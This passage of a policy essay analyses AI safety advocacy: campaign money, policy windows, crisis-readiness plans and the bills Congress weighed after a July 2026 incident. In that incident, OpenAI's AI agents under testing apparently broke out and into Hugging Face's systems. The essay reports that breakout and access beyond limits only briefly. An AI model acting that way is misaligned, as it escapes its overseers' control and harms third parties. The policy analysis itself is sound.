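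Buckhout's race shows how the strategy is meant to work. Leading the Future helped her win the nomination, and Democrats then ran an advertisement attacking her for that help. If candidates start to expect such attacks, they may refuse the industry's support, and fewer people will fear its money.

Democratic campaigns clearly thought that advertisements about holding the technology industry to account worked. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with such advertisements, and campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. But most of these advertisements were about living costs or corruption, not catastrophic risk.

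### What the exit poll measured

Advocates often cite NBC's exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent called them crucial and 33 per cent called them a major factor. Voters could give the same answers about several issues, so the figure doesn't show where AI ranked.

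Other evidence ranks AI lower as an election issue. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns. A Republican consultant quoted in McHugh, Sutton and colleagues' *Big Tech goes down with GOP* also put the Iran war and its effects at home among the top factors. A Wisconsin poll cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. In June, Rogelberg reported that a Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

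People can also dislike data centres without changing their vote. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still largely voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). AI as an issue probably helped Democrats in some close races, but the exit poll doesn't show that it decided the election. The poll is even weaker evidence of how many voters were thinking about an AI catastrophe.

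### What the money bought in Congress

Politicians don't always do what their financial backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails.

Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. He may be right about public votes on popular bills, but the industry mostly needs to stop or weaken legislation, which is easier. A grateful member can do that quietly in committee, so the industry has good reason to support candidates in safe seats. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance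 reform, predicted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office.

### Whose interest does safety money serve?

Critics say the safety movement's election money serves Anthropic. The company sells some of the most capable AI models, and strict rules might hold back its rivals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has long warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls to slow down was "very suspicious", because Chinese models were undercutting them on price.

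Sledge notes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's donations on elections. Anthropic can still influence elections indirectly, because if it pays for a non-profit's other work, the non-profit needs less from other donors, who can then give more to the super PACs. Amodei himself gave the network $1 million, and some of his researchers also contributed.

Supporters can reply that the donors believe what they say. Even Loke thinks the companies have real safety concerns alongside their "commercial anxiety", and Max von Thun, who warned of a safety cartel, says many of these views are "very genuinely held". Employees who own shares in an AI company could also lose a lot of money if strict rules slowed it down.

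A donor's motives don't determine whether a law is good. The state laws on frontier developers apply to Anthropic too, and their revenue threshold spares small competitors most of the duties. The charge of self-interest is stronger against restrictions on Chinese models or on models that anyone can download, because those would directly protect Anthropic's sales. Advocates who take the company's money could show some independence by opposing such restrictions when the safety case for them is weak.

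Relying on Anthropic's money hurts safety advocates even if the company's motives are good. It let Lasher, who agreed with much of the safety agenda, treat the Manhattan race as a quarrel between two companies and promise to ignore both. Smaller donations from many people would make that harder, but Guardrails Alliance, which collects them, has far less money than the industry's super PACs.

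## Preparing for a sudden change in political interest

Advocates march and spend on elections to make politicians care about AI. Political interest can also rise suddenly for reasons advocates don't control, such as a disaster, a scandal or a new government. Whittlestone's third path is to have proposals and contacts ready for that moment. This costs far less than running a super PAC, and a hostile government can do little to stop it. But history supports only part of the strategy's premise about how laws get made after a crisis.

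### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window in the 1980s to explain why governments suddenly act on subjects they have ignored for years. In his model, three things develop largely independently:

- **Problems** are conditions that people in government think they should do something about. A disaster or an alarming statistic can turn a familiar condition into a problem.
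- **Proposals** are ideas that officials, researchers and lobbyists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics** includes the public mood, election results, changes of minister and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics makes action possible. Major change becomes likely if someone uses that moment to bring together a problem, a proposal and political support. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often already have a favourite proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to. If nobody makes the connection in time, attention moves elsewhere and the window closes.

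The founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 fits the model. ChatGPT had made ministers want to understand AI, researchers had ideas about testing models, and Sunak was willing to listen. Some policy windows open on a schedule. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which is one reason supporters of chip controls kept trying to add their measures to it.

Political interest sometimes rises suddenly after a focusing event. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the foreign affairs institute Chatham House, describes these events as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold people's attention. It draws on the work of Thomas Birkland, who compared several kinds of disaster and found that such events lead to change mainly where organised groups are ready to use them. After earthquakes, seismologists and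 engineers pressed Congress for particular measures. No comparable group of experts pressed for action on hurricanes, and Congress did less about them. Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways too, so organisation may not fully explain why Congress responded differently.

### Were crisis laws written beforehand?

Many advocates go further and say that the laws passed after a crisis are already written before it happens. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, gives the fullest version of this argument and begins a series on how AI safety advocates could influence lawmaking after a crisis. It argues that existing proposals, existing relationships and people lawmakers already trust determine almost everything in such laws, and gives three American examples.

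The bank rescue of 2008 is the best-documented example of such preparation. Phillip Swagel, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury during the crisis, wrote an insider's account, *The Financial Crisis* (2009). After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, he and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis got much worse. It went through more than a dozen versions that spring. Swagel lists four options: the government could buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. They had in mind a fund of $500 billion but saw no prospect that Congress would approve it. Officials could ask for that much only by announcing that the economy was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

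The memo was far from a draft law. Kashkari later described it as ten pages with "No details, just concepts" (McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*). The account by gabsherm seems to confuse this spring memo with the three-page bill that the Treasury sent to Congress in September, because it says that a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crisis set the terms of the rescue.

Congress took about three weeks to pass the rescue. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) reports that the bill failed in a vote on 29 September, that falling share prices weakened some of the resistance, and that President Bush signed it on 3 October. The law provided up to $700 billion, mainly to buy bad assets. Ten days after the signing, the Treasury announced that it would invest in the banks instead, another option from the memo. It could do so because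 the act was broad enough to let it buy securities directly from banks, as Baily and Litan (2008) pointed out at the time.

Swagel and Kashkari's preparation therefore helped officials most by giving them a second option they had already considered. AI safety advocates should be more careful with broad wording, because a government that doesn't share their aims would decide how to use it.

The 2022 cyber incident reporting law fits gabsherm's claim better. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations, including one for a national law on reporting cyberattacks. Nine months later, Americans learned that hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into government agencies. The law drew heavily on the commission's work, and according to gabsherm, the government carried out about 80 per cent of the recommendations within five years. But Congress took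 more than a year after the hack to pass the law, and by then a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline, so SolarWinds may not have been the decisive event.

The evidence on the Patriot Act is thinner, since gabsherm says only that surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the main part of the act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, because the act became law 45 days after the attacks and the Clinton administration had sought some similar wiretapping powers in the 1990s. But establishing how much of the act was old would require comparing its text with the earlier proposals.

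As gabsherm acknowledges, all three laws grew out of relationships inside government. Swagel and Kashkari worked at the Treasury, and Congress had created the Solarium Commission and put some of its own members on it. An outside group with an excellent draft that no official has read is in a much weaker position. The examples also leave out prepared proposals that were not adopted after a crisis, so they can't show how much preparation improves the odds.

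A prepared text can also be useful without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments wrote this draft too, and it was ready years before enough countries agreed to adopt it, in Kigali in 2016.

### Shocks that produced little law

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that even a huge disaster may not produce good rules. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that the pandemic left few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. The Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted has no binding commitments on sharing vaccines fairly or paying for preparedness. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from, experts became partisan figures, and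 the World Health Organization had no enforcement power.

A smaller shock, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, had mixed results. The program locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but very little new international governance followed. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on the lack of any international body with authority over the problem or a procedure ready to use. New rules may also have seemed unnecessary because there was an easy remedy, a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier and many organisations hadn't installed.

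They contrast these cases with the financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules on bank capital. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Three cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, but they help in judging which AI crises might lead to a treaty. If the same software failure froze banks in New York and Shanghai, both governments would have a reason to cooperate, but if Chinese hackers used an American model to attack American hospitals, each government could blame the other.

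### How much to ask for

Advocates can also lose an opportunity by asking for too much. Leicht argued in Tech Policy Press in December 2024 that this had happened after ChatGPT's release two years earlier. Governments were suddenly interested in AI, and safety groups asked them to regulate dangers that mostly didn't exist yet. Businesses would have faced costs immediately, but people wouldn't have noticed any benefit for years.

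He thinks the warnings needed to justify such rules also damaged the advocates' credibility. These warnings led some policymakers to believe that AI would soon help people make biological weapons. When later evidence suggested the danger was still limited, those policymakers lost some trust in the people who had warned them.

Leicht's conclusion depends on advocates getting another chance. He accepts that if 2022 to 2024 was their only chance, they should have pushed harder, because what they won was too weak to last. He also concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Nobody knew in 2023 whether either was true, and nobody will know next time. Advocates can partly protect themselves against guessing wrong by preparing both a modest measure and a stronger one.

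### The parts of a readiness plan

Advocates without a readiness plan tend to say that in a crisis they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they know. Some advocates now argue that every AI policy organisation should instead keep a detailed checklist for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and revise it twice a year. A few reportedly found this kind of planning helpful after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though this is only their impression.

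Wilkinson and colleagues take three categories of events likely to trigger a change in political interest from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by scientists. People may misuse AI, for example to engineer a pathogen. AI may malfunction while controlling something important, such as a power grid. Or many services may fail together because they all rely on the same few AI companies. An organisation can list possible triggers and work out, for each one, who would be hurt, who would be blamed and which committee or ministry would take charge. It will probably get the details wrong, but much of the work will still be useful.

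A one-page proposal states the problem, the proposed measure, who would enforce it and the weakest version worth having. It has to be short because congressional aides have little time for AI. gabsherm recommends circulating proposals before a crisis, so that aides already have the solution in mind when the problem becomes urgent.

Advocates can draft legal text before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest settling a treaty's scope and main duties in advance and writing the rest as separate modules that negotiators can match to the crisis. They also suggest using existing bodies to enforce it. The same approach works for a bill. An American group, for instance, could start with California's SB 53 and keep clauses on audits and emergency shutdown ready to add.

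The plan lists the officials and aides to call, who will call each of them, and a substitute if someone is away. Officials and aides can easily ignore a stranger's call during a crisis, so they need to know the organisation already. The industry has a large head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, by gabsherm's count.

After a biological attack, a doctor may be more convincing than an AI policy researcher, as may a grid engineer after a blackout. These spokespeople have to agree in advance to speak, and practise explaining what happened without causing panic. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend rehearsing a crisis, including how to describe it to the public.

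*AI risk agility plans* recommends putting one person in charge of the whole plan, so that everyone knows who is responsible if it fails. That person should settle as much as possible in advance because, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out, an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident usually takes hours or days.

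*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises a developer's response team to start by saving its logs and recording which versions of the model were involved. The team should also keep its account of what the model did separate from any theory about why, before a convenient explanation becomes the official one. The developer will have the quickest access to the evidence, but also a reputation to protect. Outside advocates can't secure the logs themselves, but they can publicly ask the developer to preserve them and let independent investigators see them.

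An organisation that declares a crisis too early looks foolish and makes its next warning less believable, but if it waits for certainty, legislators may already have written the law. Most people will lean towards waiting because they fear embarrassment, so it helps to write down the conditions for acting while everyone is calm.

Governments can prepare in the same way. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to have emergency powers that take effect under conditions set in advance, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent misuse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has gone some way towards this. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Later guidelines for companies set four levels of severity and cover prevention, monitoring, response and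 recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider prevention underdeveloped, because most Chinese rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose hackers shut down the records and payment systems of hospitals in four American states, and news outlets report that the hackers used a frontier model stolen from its developer. A ten-person advocacy group in Washington has model theft on its list of events that could trigger political interest, and it has identified a gap in how SB 53's reporting rules cover such theft.

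The group will act when any two of three things happen: an incident disrupts a service for more than 100,000 people, an independent expert links it to a frontier model, or a congressional committee announces a hearing. The disruption meets the first condition at once. The next day a security company publishes evidence that the hackers used a frontier model, which meets the second, so the director starts the plan.

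| Period | Tasks |
|---|---|
| First day | Publish a short statement that doesn't guess at the cause; ask the developer and the hospitals to preserve their records; call the 12 congressional aides on the contact list |
| First week | Send out the one-page proposal, which would make developers report thefts within 72 hours and meet a minimum security standard; give the legal text to one Republican and one Democratic office; have a hospital director and a former security official speak to the press |
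| First month | Help witnesses prepare for the hearing; agree with allies which clauses to give up first; check the proposal against new evidence |

In the second week, investigators discover that the hackers used a model anyone can download, not a stolen one. A law on theft may still be a good idea, but it wouldn't have prevented this attack. If the group had only one draft, it would have to drop the proposal or mislead people about what the law would do. Because its text is in modules, the group can set aside the theft clause and propose pre-release safety tests for such models, along with money for hospital cyber security.

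### Reasons not to count on a shock

The hypothetical group was lucky that the attack was serious but limited, and that experts quickly connected it to AI. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that advocates will usually be so lucky.

He thinks AI could become much more dangerous without an obvious shock. A test may catch a dangerous model before release, or a supplier may become suspicious just before shipping a pathogen to an AI agent. These near misses would worry specialists but rarely make national news. Job losses might build up so slowly that no single month looks like a crisis.

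The shock might also be enormous. If safeguards stop ordinary criminals from using AI to cause serious harm, Leicht expects the first successful attackers to be determined, well-resourced groups who could do damage on a similar scale. For people who fear that humans will lose control of AI, the first unmistakable accident could be one that humanity can't recover from, and no readiness plan would help with that.

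Even a moderate disaster may not look like an AI failure. If AI contributed to a cyberattack, people might learn this only after Congress had passed a law on network security. The origins of a pathogen can take years to establish, as the argument over COVID-19 shows. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to invest in finding out quickly whether AI contributed to a disaster. The British cyberattack of November 2026 is a partial counterexample, since people suspected within days that AI tools were involved. In the United States, however, the government has dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks.

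The shock could instead draw attention to a different problem. If a fake video of a minister caused a stock market panic, politicians would probably regulate fake videos. If unemployment rose suddenly, they would consult unions and employers, not AI safety researchers. Leicht fears that the first shock will matter most because politicians will take sides and pass laws that later events can't easily undo. He recommends alliances with groups that work on other harms from AI, so that safety advocates have partners in the policy discussions whichever issue comes up first.

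A government in a hurry might also pass bad laws. For example, it might restrict the public release of new models but let companies go on training them in private. That would reduce the companies' income, which might slow them down, but outsiders would know less about what they were building. A shock could also speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States responded with a race into space. A surprising Chinese AI model could have a similar effect, and safety advocates would then need a plan for stopping bad proposals as well as promoting their own.

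The most common complaint is that waiting for a crisis becomes an excuse for doing nothing now. Leicht notes that people often defend an unpopular proposal by saying its time will come after a wake-up call, and replies that they may never get a better opportunity than today's. *AI risk agility plans* supports such planning but admits that a plan could become a reason to delay, and that it might come too late if AI advances quickly. This is a good argument against relying on a crisis, but preparing for one is easier to defend, because a group that gets to know legislative staff and drafts a workable bill can use those contacts and the bill even in a year without a crisis.

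Britain offers one small test of whether having a bill ready helps. When Burnham warned of a tipping point in November 2026, Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence was already before Parliament, but the government didn't take it up. A more modest bill might have done better, though Burnham may have preferred to start with international principles whatever advocates had ready.

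## What happened in Washington after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Advocates had long expected some shock to open a policy window, and the five months after the break-in are the best test of that idea so far. Congress had passed no law on frontier developers by early December. But in September the Republican leader of the Senate was helping to write a bill that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, a much stronger power than anything in the White House's March framework.

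### What lawmakers had ready in June

Lawmakers already had a draft bill to work from. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its safety rules resembled California's, with a published safety plan and the same $500 million revenue threshold, but some went further. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, twice as often as under the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million a day for each violation. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its existing budget.

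In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft didn't distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The limits on states and the new audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

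Leading safety groups rejected the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation started advertising against it in Trahan's home state days before the draft came out, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected people too little to justify overriding the states. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause to get their laws struck down in court, Broadband Breakfast reported. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks.

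Lawmakers already had other texts to work from. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, first introduced in 2025, would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. In the previous Congress, Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through a Senate committee. In early June, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

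### Two bills in two days

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI.

Obernolte and Trahan took the safety rules out of their June draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. (Crowell & Moring date the act itself to June, but that was when the draft appeared.) Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, used the incident to argue for it, saying in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that companies shouldn't keep such incidents "behind closed doors".

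The sponsors had also narrowed the preemption clause. It now barred states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for government purchasing and regulate the people who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But the three barred areas covered most of what the state frontier laws did. Reports differ on whether the clause kept its three-year limit. If it didn't, the new clause was narrower than the old one but would have lasted longer.

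Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, says in its press release that it developed the bill's approach (Fathom, 2026). Under this approach, the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety measures, and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom thanked the sponsors for accepting improvements "from across the field", but complained that the government would have too few ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe was imminent.

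The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Perhaps the sponsors had written most of the text before they knew these details. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do extend to a company's internal use of a model, but the Commerce Secretary could use them only against an imminent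 catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one company probably wouldn't qualify.

Then Congress slowed down. In July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills made from the rest of the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act went to a different committee and stayed there. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

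### September: the companies ask for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting for the few companies with the most capable models. He also supported requiring companies to tell an organisation promptly when their models break into its systems, which would cover an incident like the one in July. OpenAI emailed a similar request to congressional offices the same day.

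OpenAI, whose agents had caused the trouble, was quick to use the moment. It already had a policy blueprint and people to promote it. It also had commercial reasons to want a federal law, since it has long preferred one national standard to different rules in each state. But on the same day, Lehane also endorsed four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. He said the company had reconsidered because AI capabilities had recently jumped.

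Two days later, Reuters reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

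These are close to the two main duties in SB 1047, which advocates gave up after Newsom's veto. Two senior Republicans were willing to discuss them, which suggests that recent events had changed what was politically possible. Still, nobody had published a text, the sources were anonymous, and the senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

It is also unclear which event prompted the senators to act. Sources close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But Senate aides said the bill built on one from the previous Congress, and Cruz had planned his committee session before Coxon resigned. The resignation probably hurried the senators rather than giving them the idea.

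Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier development on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating within the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

### The president says no

Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the fears were overstated and that the companies could slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would end America's lead over China.

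Other Republicans were less dismissive but in no hurry to legislate. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to then turn some of them into law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September. Thune wasn't sure his own bill would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, thought no version would get a vote in the short time left before the elections.

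Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trahan, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared on the same programme at an event in Washington. Sanders also planned a closed briefing for members of Congress with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. The briefing is one of the clearer cases of safety advocates getting access because of the incident.

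But by 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. His bill would have given control of the switch to the companies, not the government. Kennedy thought nothing more ambitious could pass before the elections, and probably not in the "lame duck" session between the elections and the new Congress in January.

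### The accord and the stalled talks

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

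Like the mildest state laws, the accord relies on companies to manage their own risks, but California can fine a company that ignores its published safety plan. Some advocates already distrusted the administration's voluntary arrangements. In August the White House had shown a few companies, but not the public, the outline of a framework for reviewing new models. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the details in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and another group. A non-profit sued to obtain them.

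The accord didn't cause the Senate bill to stall, though opponents of legislation could now say that the companies had already agreed to behave. Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the elections. Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties.

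The senators may have come close again in October. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, based on anonymous sources, that objections from Anthropic had put a deal on hold. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

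If the report is accurate, Anthropic had called for caution but helped delay a law that might have restrained it. The company may simply have been protecting itself, but there is also a serious case against giving this administration an emergency power to shut down models. A Cato Institute article argues that the White House had used its model reviews arbitrarily and treated Anthropic unfairly. It argues that officials should have to persuade a judge before they shut down a model, whereas the Senate draft that Reuters described would let the company go to court only afterwards. Libertarians generally dislike regulation, but safety advocates also have reason to worry that the White House could use the power against a company it dislikes and leave a dangerous model from a friendlier company alone.

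Anthropic also took its own draft bill to lawmakers. The bill defined catastrophic risk using the thresholds already in the state laws. Its preemption clause would override state laws only on subjects the federal law regulated, so states could still act on anything Congress left out.

### What the election changed

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Within weeks Trahan changed the part of the FRONTIER Act that safety groups disliked most. Under her 19 November summary, federal law would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws.

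The act would also do more for safety. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. But Obernolte, the Republican whose name made the bill bipartisan, hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

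Advocates can claim some credit for the floor. Carson had complained in June that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling, and the state lawmakers, unions and other groups had all attacked the clause. Trahan knew from these objections what to change, but they hadn't been enough in July. She made the larger change after the election, when her party was about to take control and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

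Under the floor, someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if, say, it requires faster incident reports but fewer audits. Companies could also still face the mixture of state rules they complain about now. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) questions whether the industry would accept that. Lieu also wants a floor and was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so House Democrats may have to choose between two versions.

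They had other proposals to choose from. Scott Wiener wanted fines and independently verified safety standards, while Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan would make developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents. Other members of Congress wanted to let victims of hacking sue the developers or operators of AI agents. The last two proposals address the July break-in more directly than the Kill Switch Act does.

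### The dispute over a committee

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it as one bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up to avoid this, and that Obernolte still found the process "frustratingly slow". He had hoped to put the pieces back together for a vote in December.

Lieu and another Democrat, Bill Foster, wanted a special House committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Hakeem Jeffries, who was about to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule it out. In November some of the incoming committee chairs lobbied against the plan because they would lose part of their authority.

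Senate Democrats had a similar argument. John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee and asked both candidates for party leader to have a plan for AI on their first day. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees made no sense, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had promised comprehensive legislation but hadn't said whether he wanted a new committee.

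A special committee would give advocates one place to take their case and could keep investigating after news coverage faded. But in the House such committees usually can't send bills to the floor, so the chairs of the standing committees would still control the legislation. Setting one up might also take up weeks when members are most interested.

### The veto

From January the Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills will need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach 60. Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

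The Cato article concludes that only a light and narrow law can pass. It also favours such a law, but the numbers support its conclusion. The best hope for something stronger is that some Republicans will want it. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. Supporters could also put AI rules into a bill that Trump wants for other reasons, as members of both parties were doing with chip controls and the defence bill. But Trump could still ask his party to remove a clause he objected to, as he did with the GAIN AI Act.

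Preemption also remained unsettled. Keith reports that the speakers at Fiefia's December panel agreed that AI needed more oversight but disagreed about whether a federal law should replace the states' rules.

### Who wrote the proposals

Most of the serious proposals drew on texts or ideas from before July, which supports the claim that lawmakers use what already exists. The evidence that safety advocates wrote them is much weaker.

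| Proposal | Main sponsors | Did the text exist before July? | What advocates contributed | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Much of it, in the June draft | Fathom promoted its system of verifiers; other groups fought the preemption clause | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Not known | Not known, though SB 1047's supporters had promoted shutdown rules | In committee |
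| Testing by the Energy Department | Hawley and Blumenthal | Yes | Not known | Not passed |
| Duty of care and power to block models | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Partly, in an earlier bill | Coxon's warning added urgency; no safety group is known to have drafted it | No published text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Not known | ControlAI had offered lawmakers a narrower ban | In committee |

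The FRONTIER Act is the best example of how preparation helped. Its sponsors could introduce it within two days because they had spent months drafting it and had already heard the objections. The Senate negotiators started with an old bill but had to agree on new powers in the last few weeks before an election, and they ran out of time.

Advocates' accounts of their preparation are mixed. A few found their readiness plans helpful, but one advocate who recommends such plans admitted they hadn't finished one. Another thought advocates could do more in the autumn than most people realised, or could have if they had prepared better. These are informal comments from a few people, but they fit the public record. Safety groups were quick to oppose preemption, which they had fought twice before, but they had no bill of their own that they all wanted Congress to pass.

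### Missed, late or still to come

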